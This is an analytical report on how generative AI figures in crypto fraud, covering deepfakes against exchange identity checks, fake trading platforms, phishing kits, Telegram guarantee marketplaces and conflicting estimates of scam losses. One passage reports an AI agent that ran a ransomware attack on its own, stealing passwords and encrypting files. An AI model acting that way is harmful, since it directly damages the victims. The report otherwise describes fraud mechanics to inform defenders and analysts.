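A gang can use a false identity to win a victim's trust. IFEC's *Beware of “Face-swapping” Online Friends*, a warning from a Hong Kong investor education body, describes scammers who pose as doctors, military officers and investment advisers. A gang can also use a false identity to open an account at an exchange, where it can turn the stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money without giving anyone's real name.

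Exchanges try to prevent this with an identity check, often called KYC, for "know your customer". A new customer usually submits an identity document and then a selfie or short video. Software compares the two faces to catch someone using another person's passport. It also performs a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, to catch someone using a picture of the passport's owner.

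TRM Labs reports that vendors sell complete packages of AI-generated documents, including passports, proof of address and letters from supposed lawyers or accountants. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026), which sells fraud prevention services, lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards as the documents criminals fake most. It also reports a 180 percent rise in attacks over a year but, like TRM's 500 percent figure, this percentage alone does not show whether the attacks are common.

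Criminals may use the same false identity again after the account is open. If an exchange freezes suspicious funds, it may ask the customer to repeat the liveness check. TRM has seen criminals offer to pass this second check so that the exchange releases the money. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, warned about such a service in 2024. A fake face that passes both checks can therefore be worth much more to a gang than the price of opening an account.

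Deepfakes are still a minority of the attempts to fool these systems. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links them to one in five attempts to deceive biometric checks, which verify someone's face or another physical feature. Entrust sells identity checks, so it has little reason to play down the threat. The research arm of Binance, the crypto exchange, said in The Next Web that about 80 percent of attacks against the exchange involve some identity-check fraud, but this can include stolen or borrowed documents as well as AI.

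### What detection achieves

According to The Next Web, the identity verification company Socure found that injection attacks defeat standard liveness checks about 58 percent of the time. In these attacks, the system receives a prepared video instead of a live camera picture. Socure estimated that an attacker needs roughly $20 and 30 minutes to defeat a check. Socure and Zyphe, a company whose figures it cites, both sell products that detect such attacks, so they benefit if customers believe that standard checks are weak.

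Independent laboratories have reported far better results for particular products:

| Product | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oz Forensics, 2025 | BixeLab | Blocked every injection attack and rejected no genuine users |
| iProov, reported February 2026 | An independent laboratory | Blocked every injection attack |
| Incode, reported May 2026 | SocialProof Security | No successful attacks on mobile, some on the web until Incode fixed the faults |

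The Oz Forensics result in Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* is especially useful because it covers both kinds of error, accepting fakes and rejecting real users. No exchange could use a system that blocked every fake by rejecting everybody. InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* (2026) reports only how well attacks were blocked.

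The Incode test reveals the most about weaknesses. According to Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing*, testers repeatedly got injection attacks past the browser version and had mixed results with deepfakes. Incode fixed the problems and passed a second test. It concluded that a phone app gives materially stronger protection because it can verify more about the device than a website can. If an exchange offers both, attackers may therefore be able to avoid the app's stronger protection by using the website.

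Socure's 58 percent and the laboratories' zero could both be accurate, because they describe different products. A company that pays for a test expects to pass, and one that fails has no reason to announce it. Few companies have taken part. In *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud*, the vendor ADVANCE.AI says it was one of only four worldwide to have completed BixeLab's evaluation of injection attacks by June 2026. An exchange using another product may have much weaker protection.

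If a laboratory makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a gang that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one account. Limiting repeated attempts and having exchanges warn each other about suspicious faces could therefore matter as much as a slightly better detector.

Test results can also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Academic deepfake research paper suggests liveness detection vulnerable* describes an earlier study which found that many commercial liveness services could detect older kinds of deepfake but were unprepared for newer ones. In August 2026, Reality Defender, another detection company, registered a synthetic face in Google's selfie sign-in system. ID Tech Wire's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test* notes that the company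 made only two attempts, so the test shows a weakness existed but not how often an attack would succeed.

The Biometrics Institute (2026) recommends combining liveness checks with evidence that the picture comes from a real camera and with signals that are not visible in the image. This should make fakes harder to use, but it can't stop a real person from opening an account with their own passport and handing it to a gang. According to TRM Labs, criminals already cash out partly through networks of such people, known as money mules. If fakes become less reliable, gangs will probably recruit more mules.

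## Fake investment platforms and the market in scam tools

In an investment fraud, the friendly messages and video calls lead to a website that looks like a trading platform but makes no trades. The scammers use it to collect deposits and to keep the victim from noticing that the money is gone. They can build such a site themselves, with or without AI, or buy one ready-made from the online markets that also sell face-swap software and stolen personal data.

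### How the platform deceives its victim

A fake investment platform copies the look of an exchange or broker, sometimes a specific one. The U.S. Department of Justice seized a domain that the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar was using for such a site. FastBull reports that the site posed as Tickmill, a financial services firm, so a suspicious victim who searched for the name would have found a real company.

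After opening an account, the victim sees price charts, buttons for placing orders and a balance. To add money, they buy cryptocurrency at a real exchange and send it to an address shown on the fake site. The money goes directly to the scammers, as the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* explains, and they launder it through other accounts. The balance is a number in the scammers' database, which they can raise at will. The charts can follow real market prices, so comparing them with another site may not reveal the fraud.

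Suppose a victim deposits $1,000 and the balance climbs to $1,300. They ask to withdraw $200, and it arrives, because the scammers send back $200 of the victim's own money. Having tested the platform much as a careful person would, the victim deposits another $20,000. When the balance reaches $60,000 and they try to withdraw it all, customer support tells them to pay $8,000 in tax first. If they pay, they will have lost $28,800, and support will come up with another fee.

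The demand for tax is persuasive because the victim compares $8,000 with the $60,000 they think they own. It is also the clearest sign of fraud, because a real broker could deduct a fee from the customer's balance. Here the balance doesn't exist, so the scammers have to ask for new money.

In April 2026, US authorities seized 503 of these sites at once, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. But a gang that loses one site can easily open another under a new name, so the number of scams can grow much faster than the number of gangs. This may partly explain why TRM Labs counted 164 percent more pig-butchering scams over the past year, while the losses from crypto investment fraud that victims reported to the FBI rose by only about a quarter from 2024 to 2025.

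### What generative AI adds to the site

Generative AI can write the site's code and text, draw a logo, create portraits of invented staff and answer questions in the support chat. The fake dating apps that Anthropic found show that scammers build whole products this way. There is less evidence about support chats. TRM Labs writes that scammers can use LLMs to run fake help desks, but it describes no trading platform that did.

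The report's best examples involve invented people. MetaMax, one of the largest pyramid schemes of 2024, promised large returns for engaging with social media content. Its chief executive was apparently an AI-generated avatar that the organisers had ordered from another company. MetaMax targeted people worldwide, particularly in the Philippines, and took in close to $200 million. An investment site called Babit invented avatars for its supposed staff. TRM Labs could tell at a glance that they were probably AI-generated, but expects such images to become harder to recognise.

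Earlier scams typically used pictures of real people, and someone who searched for a stolen photograph might find its real owner. Scammers avoid that risk by generating a face for an invented chief executive. They also don't have to hire a person to play the role, who could be arrested and tell the police who hired them.

These advantages do not show that the avatar brought in the $200 million. Pyramid schemes grow because members recruit friends and relatives, and early members can show that they were paid. A hired actor might have worked as well. The avatar probably saved MetaMax the cost and risk of hiring one, a small saving for a scheme of that size.

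Scammers can build much of a fake platform without generative AI. Copying Tickmill's pages works better than asking a model for a new design, because the scammers want the victim to recognise them. Ordinary software can store an invented balance and display market prices. The scammers still need people to visit the site, an address to receive the money and a way to launder it. They also have to decide when to let a victim withdraw some money, and in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior specialists handled that stage.

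In its February article, TRM Labs wrote that AI allowed fraud to be "automated, templated, and continuously refined", but templates are much older than generative AI. A developer could build one fake exchange and sell copies to many gangs long before AI models could write code.

TRM Labs found that people who buy drugs online warn each other about markets that seem "vibe-coded", or built by giving instructions to an AI model, because they expect poor security. Most fraud victims have less experience judging criminal websites than drug buyers do, so a carelessly designed fake exchange may put off fewer of them.

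### AI as bait

Scammers can use AI to deceive people, or they can pretend to sell AI as bait, as with the AI-branded lures TRM describes. They can also do both in the same scam.

| | The scammers claim to sell an AI product | The scammers offer something else |
|---|---|---|
| They use generative AI | A deepfake Elon Musk recommends an "AI-powered" trading platform | MetaMax's AI-generated chief executive promises returns for using social media |
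| They use no generative AI | A site built by hand shows invented profits from a trading bot | A stream of a genuine interview advertises a fake giveaway |

The deepfake of Musk in the table comes from the November 2023 Chainabuse report. TRM Labs estimates that the scammer behind it took in more than $3.3 million between July 2023 and February 2024.

A fraudster who promises high returns has to say where they come from. An AI trading bot is a useful answer because few customers expect to understand how an AI system picks its trades. This may help explain how quickly the pitch reached 17 percent of crypto scams, the share TRM Labs found.

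That figure covers only scams with working websites, and the shares of victims and of money could be quite different. A gang that opens 20 sites for the same fake bot may count 20 times. The figure excludes scams that take place entirely in a chat app and those whose sites the police have already taken down.

In 2025, 6 percent of investment fraud complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. If 17 percent of fake investment sites claimed to sell AI, and each drew as many complaints as other sites did, we would expect about 17 percent of complaints to mention it, even if no scammer used a deepfake or an LLM. The lower figure suggests that each AI-branded site catches fewer people. The comparison is loose because the FBI's figure includes frauds without cryptocurrency, and TRM counted websites in August 2026, by which time the pitch may have become more common.

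The same comparison suggests that the FBI's 6 percent may not measure how many scammers use AI, because complaints about scams that only advertise an AI product could account for all of it. The FBI could check by separating these complaints from those about a suspected deepfake or chatbot.

Counting scams that use fake AI products as bait also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 complaints in one year include 20 about scammers who used AI and 10 about imaginary AI trading bots. A few years later, another 1,000 include 40 about scammers who used AI and 170 about the bots. A count of "AI scams" would rise sevenfold, from 30 to 210, although scammers' reported use of AI had only doubled. If scammers then switched to bait that had nothing to do with AI, the count would fall sharply, even if all of them had started using LLMs.

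### Phishing kits and the 200,000 websites

A Chinese-language vendor sold Lighthouse, one of the best-known phishing kits, on Telegram, and the scammers behind the E-ZPass texts used it. The kit included hundreds of templates, tools for setting up web domains and features for evading detection. According to Burns Koven, in 20 days scammers used about 200,000 websites made with Lighthouse to attract well over a million potential victims in at least 121 countries.

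That is 10,000 websites a day, or about seven a minute. Templates can explain this volume without AI. Once someone has made a convincing copy of a toll operator's payment page, ordinary software can publish it unchanged at thousands of web addresses. A generative model would add little to that step and could introduce mistakes. AI could still have helped to translate pages or design new templates, and sellers of such kits have good reason to use it for that.

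A million potential victims across 200,000 websites is about five per website. Many of the sites were probably spares, because browsers and phone companies block fake pages soon after people report them. The number of websites is therefore a better indication of how quickly scammers expect to lose them than of how many people they reach.

The victim figure is also easy to misread. Asia Times, citing a lawsuit by Google, describes more than a million people as duped, while Burns Koven calls them potential victims, a term that would cover someone who opened the page and closed it again without losing anything.

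Lighthouse earned surprisingly little, just over $1.5 million in cryptocurrency over three years, from more than 7,000 deposits averaging a little over $200. Asia Times also reports the prices that Cisco Talos, a security company, found for toll-scam kits: $50 for a full-featured version and $20 for updates and support. Google said in its lawsuit that the toll scam took in $1 billion, also over three years. If all these figures are right, the scammers paid Lighthouse about $1.50 for every $1,000 they stole. Any payments outside the blockchain would raise that amount, but it would have to be many times higher before the price of software mattered much to the scammers. They would therefore save very little even if AI let every gang write its own kit for free.

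Gary Warner of DarkTower was tracking eight large Chinese-language Telegram groups that sold services to criminals. Each had several vendors offering ways to send phishing messages to phones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the specialists in this trade include developers who write the software, data brokers who sell lists of targets, spammers who send the messages, thieves who turn stolen card details into money, and administrators who run the forums where they meet.

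### How a marketplace makes criminals trust each other

When a gang buys software from an anonymous seller on Telegram, the seller may take the money and vanish, and the gang can't complain to the police. Guarantee marketplaces solve this problem by acting as intermediaries. Lawfare's *Telegram Is Cooperating With Authorities, for Now* describes how their administrators vet merchants, hold payments in escrow and run bots that check whether each side has kept its promise.

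Suppose a gang wants to buy a $3,000 face-swap package. It sends the money to the marketplace, which tells the seller it has arrived. The seller then delivers the software, and once the gang confirms that it works, the marketplace pays the seller. If the software never arrives, the marketplace refunds the gang.

Merchants also leave a deposit that the marketplace can use to compensate cheated customers, according to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. Buyers can judge from the size of the deposit how much a merchant would lose by cheating them. Most merchants leave between a few hundred and a thousand dollars in USDT, but Tajin, a phishing and money laundering group, claimed to have left 208,848 USDT with one marketplace, as Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin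 Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) reports.

Customers also rate the sellers, and Burns Koven notes that vendors build a reputation through public statements about their reliability, much as they would on a legal shopping site. Some distrust remains, and Tajin still complained about trust problems with the people who had supplied it with payment cards.

The marketplaces sell scammers nearly everything they need. Merchants on one of them, Tudou Guarantee, offered stolen personal data, ready-made investment platforms, phishing websites, and face-swapping and voice-cloning software, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Others offered to launder the proceeds. Robinson writes that some merchants sold tasers and electrified shackles of the kind scam compounds use on trafficked workers.

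An AI vendor on such a marketplace is therefore one of thousands of suppliers, and a gang can buy face-swap software, a fake exchange and a list of targets there in a single day.

Tools account for little of the money that moves through these marketplaces. TRM Labs estimates that Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks handled over $103 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $123 million in 2020. Part of that growth probably reflects better identification. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) nearly doubled the company's estimate of illicit crypto payments for 2023, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, largely because it had since identified more organisations, such as vendors on the Huione marketplace.

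Most of the money presumably belongs to customers of the launderers, since laundering involves far larger sums than software sales. By Robinson's figures, Xinbi, another marketplace, was handling about $35 million a day in 2026, or roughly as much each hour as Lighthouse earned in three years.

### Huione closes and its vendors move

Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang Guarantee, opened in 2021 and became the largest illicit online marketplace on record. It handled at least $31 billion, compared with $216 million for Silk Road, the drug market that made such sites famous. Huione Guarantee belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that also ran a payments business.

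In May 2025, FinCEN moved to name Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern", a step that can cut a foreign company off from American banks. Telegram then banned thousands of the marketplace's channels. On 13 May, the marketplace announced that it was closing because of the removals, according to CryptoSlate's *Telegram takes down $35 billion black-market networks, but illicit operators plan comeback*. FinCEN completed its rule in October. In June 2026, US authorities seized a cloud computing account that had helped run the marketplace, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group* reports.

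RUSI's commentary describes the closure as closer to a rebranding. Huione encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, in which it owned a significant stake, and Tudou handled another $14.6 billion. Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, after the fall of Prince Group, the Cambodian conglomerate whose chairman the US had indicted.

Xinbi gained the most. Telegram had removed its channels in May 2025 too, but Xinbi opened new ones and Telegram let them stay. Telegram told researchers it had decided to stop banning guarantee marketplaces because they gave Chinese users a way around limits on moving money abroad. Robinson describes Xinbi as almost entirely devoted to scams, though some customers may well have used the marketplaces to avoid those limits.

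TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* found that Xinbi's inflows nearly doubled between the spring and late 2025, while Huione's fell by almost 100 percent and Tudou's by more than 70 percent. Xinbi's $35 million a day comes to almost $13 billion a year, well above the roughly $8 billion a year that Huione averaged over its four years. Huione's volume was probably above its average by the end, so the closures may have reduced the trade somewhat, but they did not stop it.

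Estimates of Xinbi's total transaction volume vary. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026), issued when the US sanctioned the marketplace on 9 September 2026, puts it at over $24 billion since about 2022. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) gives more than $36 billion, of which $17 billion was inflows. TRM's earlier total was also about twice its reported inflows, so the company probably counts each dollar both when it enters the marketplace and when it leaves.

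### The action against Xinbi

The sanctions came with a court order to seize Xinbi's Telegram channels. The main channel disappeared the same day, and Telegram banned the marketplace. DarkTower had counted more than 4,600 vendors on the marketplace the week before, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). US authorities also seized $52.8 million, including $12 million from two wallets Xinbi used to collect payments from vendors.

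Those two wallets may matter more than their size suggests, because a guarantee marketplace works only if people believe it can return their money. Xinbi had to tell its users that releasing frozen funds was slow and difficult, and it said it would move from USDT to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Elliptic as saying that the risk of a freeze "undermines the core mechanism these marketplaces rely on to function".

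Xinbi had prepared for losing Telegram by moving merchants to SafeW, an encrypted messaging app, from about June 2025 and by launching its own payment app, XinbiPay. The US therefore also sanctioned the developers of both apps. Xinbi appeared to be offline the next day. Robinson told Reddick that it would probably try to rebuild, but that the sanctions would make this very challenging. Dozens of similar marketplaces already existed.

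Vendors can switch marketplaces quickly. Tajin stopped trading on Dabai in April 2026 and was on Xinbi by about May. Recorded Future says the marketplaces strictly require vendors to use only one at a time, and Tajin seems to have complied. Burns Koven told the Senate that most vendors advertise on several platforms and don't depend on any of them. Both accounts could be accurate if vendors advertise widely but keep a deposit in only one place, or if many of them ignore the rule.

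When a marketplace closes, a vendor who already advertises elsewhere loses little more than a deposit. A vendor who has to start again on a new marketplace also loses years of reviews, and for a while customers can't distinguish that vendor from a newcomer who plans to cheat them.

When a marketplace closes, the gangs lose less than the vendors do, at least at first. They keep the fake exchanges and face-swap programs they have already bought, but have a harder time finding new suppliers or getting help when the software stops working. Losing that help could matter for deepfakes, since Haotian AI's customers were mainly paying for technical support, but a fake trading site that already works needs much less of it.

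## Whether AI has made fraud more profitable

In its February article, TRM Labs argues that AI improves scammers' margins in several ways. More of the people they contact will pay, because a gang can run thousands of small campaigns at once and keep the versions that work best. Each contact costs less because software replaces workers, so fraud "scales with compute" instead of headcount. Victims are less likely to recover their money, because crypto payments settle quickly and are hard to reverse.

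The point about recovery has little to do with AI, since crypto payments were just as hard to reverse before ChatGPT. AI could make recovery harder by speeding up laundering, but TRM Labs, writing about ransomware, suggests that AI would add little to laundering because swap services and mixers already automate it.

The claims about costs and success rates are more plausible. An AI specialist at a crime syndicate made both claims to Gressel and colleagues in November 2024, saying of language models, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

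### A gang's profit as a sum

A simple formula shows how much these savings could matter:

profit = (contacts × success rate × average loss) − (cost per contact × contacts) − fixed costs

Contacts are the people the gang starts a conversation with. The success rate is the share of them who pay, and the average loss is the average amount those victims pay. Fixed costs, such as rent and the fake trading site, stay the same no matter how many people the gang contacts.

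Suppose a gang's workers contact 20,000 people a year at a cost of $50 per contact. One in 100 loses $10,000. The gang takes in $2 million, spends $1 million on contacts and $400,000 on fixed costs, and keeps $600,000. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a contact to $5.

| Invented figures | People contacted | Victims who pay | Money taken | Total costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 20,000 | 200 | $2.0 million | $1.4 million | $0.6 million |
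| AI, same number of contacts | 20,000 | 200 | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| AI, five times the contacts, all equally likely to pay | 100,000 | 1,000 | $10.0 million | $0.9 million | $9.1 million |
| AI, five times the contacts, the extra people a tenth as likely to pay | 100,000 | 280 | $2.8 million | $0.9 million | $1.9 million |
| AI, five times the contacts, but staff to close only 300 deals | 100,000 | 300 | $3.0 million | $0.9 million | $2.1 million |

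In the second row, the gang makes two and a half times its original profit without stealing any more money. A blockchain analyst would see no change, because the blockchain records what victims pay but not most of what the gang spends on workers. AI could therefore have made fraud much more profitable even if scam inflows had not risen.

The third row is closest to TRM's argument. Profit rises about fifteenfold, but only if the extra 80,000 people are as easy to defraud as the first 20,000. That is unlikely, because gangs already drop people who have little money or keep raising doubts.

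Contacting someone is profitable when the success rate times the average loss per victim exceeds the cost of the contact. At $50 a contact and $10,000 a victim, a scammer breaks even if one person in 200 pays. At $5 a contact, one in 2,000 is enough. Cheap contacts therefore matter most when there are many people human workers would not have had time to pursue. In the fourth row, one in 1,000 of these extra people pays. Contacting them adds $400,000 to profit with AI but would lose $3.2 million with human workers. Five times as many contacts bring in only 40 percent more money.

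In the last row, the senior specialists who ask for the money limit how many victims the gang can defraud. If they can handle only 300 victims a year, the gang would make more profit by stopping at 30,000 contacts. Alternatively, it could keep contacting people and send the specialists only the richest of those who seem ready to pay. Victims would then lose more on average, even though AI had only made the early conversations cheaper.

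### Limits that cheaper messages do not remove

TRM Labs writes that failed attempts cost attackers little. That is true of the text of a message, but attackers also need an account to send it from. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up dating and social media profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100. If a platform closes a profile after it has reached 50 people, the identity has cost $1.40 to $2 per person, even if the AI model is free.

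The formula also describes one gang at a time. If every gang makes five times as many contacts, they will often reach the same people, who will give less attention to each message and get better at recognising the fraud. TRM Labs wrote in *Scam and fraud volumes declined in 2024, but remain a significant threat* that pig-butchering gangs find it harder to find victims as more people learn how the scheme works. The first gangs to use AI might gain a lot, while later ones need it just to keep up.

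Difficulty collecting payment can also limit profits. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed a ransomware attack in which an AI agent stole passwords and encrypted files with no human directing the technical work. According to TRM Labs, the victim had no reliable way to pay because the agent had not set up the negotiation and payment systems that human gangs usually prepare. TRM concludes that AI has not yet fundamentally changed the economics of ransomware. The number of active groups rose 21 percent from 2024 to 2025, but total ransom payments were flat or slightly down.

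### An estimate for phishing

Heiding and colleagues applied a similar formula to their spear-phishing experiment. They assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payoff of $136 each. They subtracted the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour to account for what the scammer could have earned in an ordinary job.

| Phishing model, 2024 | Human expert | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 54 percent | 54 percent |
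| Money taken per email sent | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Emails per hour of human time | 2 | 60 |
| Profit per hour, after the wage | −$2 | $95 |

The AI emails earn no more than the expert's emails, so the whole gain in profit comes from saving time. Cheaper models would change little, because running the AI cost only about four cents an email. Building the tool took an estimated $16,120 of an engineer's time, and a scammer would need to target about 10,200 people to recover that cost.

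The 2.35 percent conversion rate is the weakest number. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they used the median rate at which legitimate online marketing turns clicks into sales. At their low estimate of 0.6 percent, a scammer using the automated emails earns about $18 an hour and has to target more than 54,000 people to recover the cost of the tool.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as its authors acknowledge. Suppose each click requires ten minutes of a person's work. Sixty AI emails produce about 32 clicks, which would take more than five hours to follow up, and profit would fall from $95 an hour to about $10. That is still better than the human expert's loss, but most of the gain is gone. Pig butchering takes far more than ten minutes of follow-up, so the phishing result is probably weak evidence of how much AI adds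 there.

### What crypto scams take in

If AI had raised scammers' takings as sharply as in the third row of the invented example, estimates of scam inflows should show the increase. But the estimates differ so much that whether the increase appears can depend on which one is used.

| Estimate | 2024, as first published | 2024, as revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, sent to fraud schemes | $10.7 billion | $38 billion | $35 billion |
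| Chainalysis, received by scams | $9.9 billion | $12 billion | $14 billion, expected to pass $17 billion |
| FBI, reported losses involving cryptocurrency | $9.3 billion | | $11.4 billion |

Even the $23 billion that TRM describes as verified for 2025, which excludes public complaints, is well above Chainalysis's $14 billion to $17 billion. The two companies presumably identify different addresses and define scams differently. The $30 billion in TRM's February article matches neither its verified figure nor its full total. It does not seem to be a correction, because TRM used $35 billion again in August.

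TRM Labs' revision for 2024 is harder to explain. The company first reported that scams had received at least $10.7 billion, 40 percent less than in 2023, and warned that the figure would rise as victims came forward. A year later it put the total at $38 billion, more than three and a half times as much. Over a similar period, Chainalysis raised its own 2024 estimate by only 21 percent.

Late discovery probably accounts for only part of TRM's increase. The first report put Ponzi and pyramid schemes at $4.3 billion for 2024. TRM Labs later reported a 49 percent rise to $6.1 billion for 2025, which implies about $4.1 billion for 2024. The 2024 estimate for these schemes had barely changed, so the extra $27 billion must have come from other kinds of fraud.

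TRM's totals for all illicit crypto suggest that it changed what it counts. Kirui (2025), in *Crypto Fraud Losses Fall, But Hacking Sees a 17% Jump in 2024*, reported TRM's first total for 2024 as $45 billion, which TRM later raised by $19.5 billion to $64.5 billion. Scams cannot have added $27 billion to the total unless TRM cut its estimates for other crimes or moved some of them into the scam category. TRM may also have left part of the $38 billion out of the total.

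TRM probably added addresses from Chainabuse complaints, which the earlier report discussed separately. But if complaints contributed about $12 billion in 2024, as they did in 2025, the remaining $26 billion would still be well over twice the original estimate.

Chainalysis's figures are easier to compare from year to year. According to Asia Times, its annual estimates grow by an average of 24 percent between reports, so it projects that its $14 billion estimate for 2025 will rise to more than $17 billion. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* compares the $14 billion with the revised figure of $12 billion for 2024. This understates the rise because the 2024 figure had an extra year to be revised upward. Comparing the first estimates for each year, $9.9 billion and $14 billion, gives a rise of 41 percent. By either comparison, scam inflows grew far less than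 sixfold.

### The FBI comparison and the missing victims

The Thomson Reuters article *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) gives the FBI's figure for 2024 crypto scam losses as $16.6 billion, well above the estimates from TRM and Chainalysis, but this appears to be the FBI's total for all internet crime. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) describes it as losses to scammers and cybercriminals generally, and White, who writes about the crypto industry, puts the cryptocurrency part at $9.3 billion.

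With the smaller figure, victims instead reported slightly less to the FBI than either company had first found on the blockchain. But the FBI's reports come mainly from Americans, so the companies may still have been missing a lot of fraud.

Marrinan also estimates that real losses could be as high as $110 billion, by assuming that the $16.6 billion came from the 15 percent of victims who report. Starting from $9.3 billion, the same calculation gives $62 billion. Even the lower figure is too high if victims who don't report lose less on average than those who do. Marrinan acknowledges that the calculation is not academically rigorous.

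The same adjustment doesn't work for blockchain totals, because a single complaint can reveal an address that received money from hundreds of people who never complained. TRM Labs nevertheless writes that scams are "undercounted by up to 85%" when discussing its $35 billion. Taken literally, that means the true total could be as high as $233 billion. The February article uses the same percentage differently, saying that the true harm could be up to 85 percent above the observed amount, which would put it at about $55 billion.

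### Why scam inflows did not rise sixfold

TRM's count of AI-enabled scams rose about sixfold, yet its estimate of all scam inflows fell by 8 percent. TRM's explanation is late reporting, which could easily account for the fall. An earlier drop in TRM's estimates for all illicit crypto almost disappeared when TRM revised the figures. Fortune (2024) reported a drop of about a third between 2022 and 2023, from $49.5 billion to around $35 billion. By January 2026, TRM Labs had raised the two figures to $75.4 billion and $73.3 billion, which reduced the drop to 3 percent.

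However, late reporting can explain the lack of a very large rise only if the 2025 estimate eventually grows several times more than the 2024 estimate does. A better explanation is that AI-enabled scams took a small share of the money in 2024. If they took more than about 15 percent, a sixfold increase would have put them above the 2025 total for all scams. If they took 1 percent, the same increase would have added less than $2 billion, which a small decline in other scams could offset.

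The FBI's figures suggest that AI's share of losses was small, at least for AI that victims notice. About 6 percent of reported cryptocurrency losses in 2025 were AI-related. Applying that share to TRM's $35 billion gives $2.1 billion. If AI-related losses had grown sixfold to reach that level, they would have risen from $350 million, an increase of about $1.75 billion. TRM has since changed its estimate for 2024 by about 15 times that increase.

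Existing gangs may also have started using AI without taking more money. A compound that starts translating its messages with a model adds to the number of AI-enabled scams even if its victims lose the same amount as before. The second row of the invented example shows this case, in which profit rises but takings do not.

There is only weak evidence that law enforcement held total scam inflow down while AI pushed it up. TRM partly credited law enforcement, including freezes of USDT, for a possible 58 percent fall in pig butchering in 2024. But that figure came from the early data behind TRM's $10.7 billion estimate, and the FBI recorded a 66 percent rise in cryptocurrency losses for the same year. Freezing money that has already reached a scammer also doesn't reduce inflow. Enforcement does that only if it stops payments before they are sent, warns off victims or puts gangs out of business.

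The 500 percent figure probably counts complaints, which can rise as victims become more aware of AI. If so, the two TRM figures do not contradict each other, but the 500 percent figure also provides no evidence that AI has increased the amount stolen.

Longer trends do not show a clear effect either. FBI-reported cryptocurrency losses grew by 66 percent in 2024 but only 22 percent in 2025, although scammers' use of AI was presumably still spreading. Chainalysis expects 2025 to set a record for scam revenue, but Burns Koven told the Senate that scams had received more than $12 billion in each of the past five years, including 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

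### Larger payments and more scams

Two other figures suggest that scams are becoming more productive. Asia Times reports that Chainalysis found the average scam payment rose 253 percent, from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. TRM's count of pig-butchering scams also rose, by 164 percent.

In Chainalysis's data, the average scam payment grew much more than total inflows. Dividing total inflows by the average payment gives about 15 million payments in 2024 ($12 billion divided by $782) and about 5 million in 2025 ($14 billion divided by $2,764). This is a drop of about two-thirds, if the averages and totals cover the same scams. We would expect an increase if AI's main effect had been to let scammers reach more people.

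The scams that Chainalysis linked to AI vendors received more transfers than other scams, but the transfers were about the same size. This is some evidence against AI having increased payments by making scammers more persuasive or helping them find richer victims. A shift towards impersonation scams, whose average payment rose even faster, could also have raised the overall average. The average would also rise if Chainalysis had identified fewer of the scams that collect many small payments.

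By TRM's count, however, each scam took in roughly half as much as before if total takings grew by only about a quarter, as the FBI's figure for crypto investment fraud did. This is a rough estimate because the two sources don't cover exactly the same periods or scams. Gangs that open many cheap sites, each with few victims, would produce this pattern.

Payments can get larger while each scam takes in less, if each scam has fewer paying victims. Neither the size of payments nor the takings per scam gives the amount a gang earns per person it contacts, which the argument about conversion rates depends on. To calculate that, analysts would also need to know how many people received a message and never paid, and a blockchain has no record of those people.

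## Following and freezing the money

The blockchain records where a victim's money goes after payment, so investigators who act quickly can intercept it before the scammers turn it into cash. TRM Labs found that fraud networks used to leave large sums of stablecoins untouched for long periods, but since 2024 many have moved the money within 48 hours.

### From the victim's account to cash

Suppose a victim transfers $50,000 from a bank to an exchange, buys USDT and sends it to the address shown on a fake trading site. Someone without an exchange account might instead use a crypto kiosk, a machine that takes cash and sends cryptocurrency to the address the customer enters. The money then typically goes through several more stages.

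| Stage | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The victim buys cryptocurrency | The bank, exchange or kiosk operator |
| Payment | The exchange or kiosk sends it to the scammers' address | The exchange or kiosk operator, before sending |
| Holding | The USDT stays at that address, often for less than 48 hours | Tether, which issues USDT |
| Conversion | The scammers swap it for ether or DAI | Usually nobody, unless the swap service cooperates |
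| Return to a stablecoin | They swap it back into USDT or USDC | The issuer |
| Cash-out | A broker or exchange pays them ordinary money | The broker or exchange, if it cooperates |

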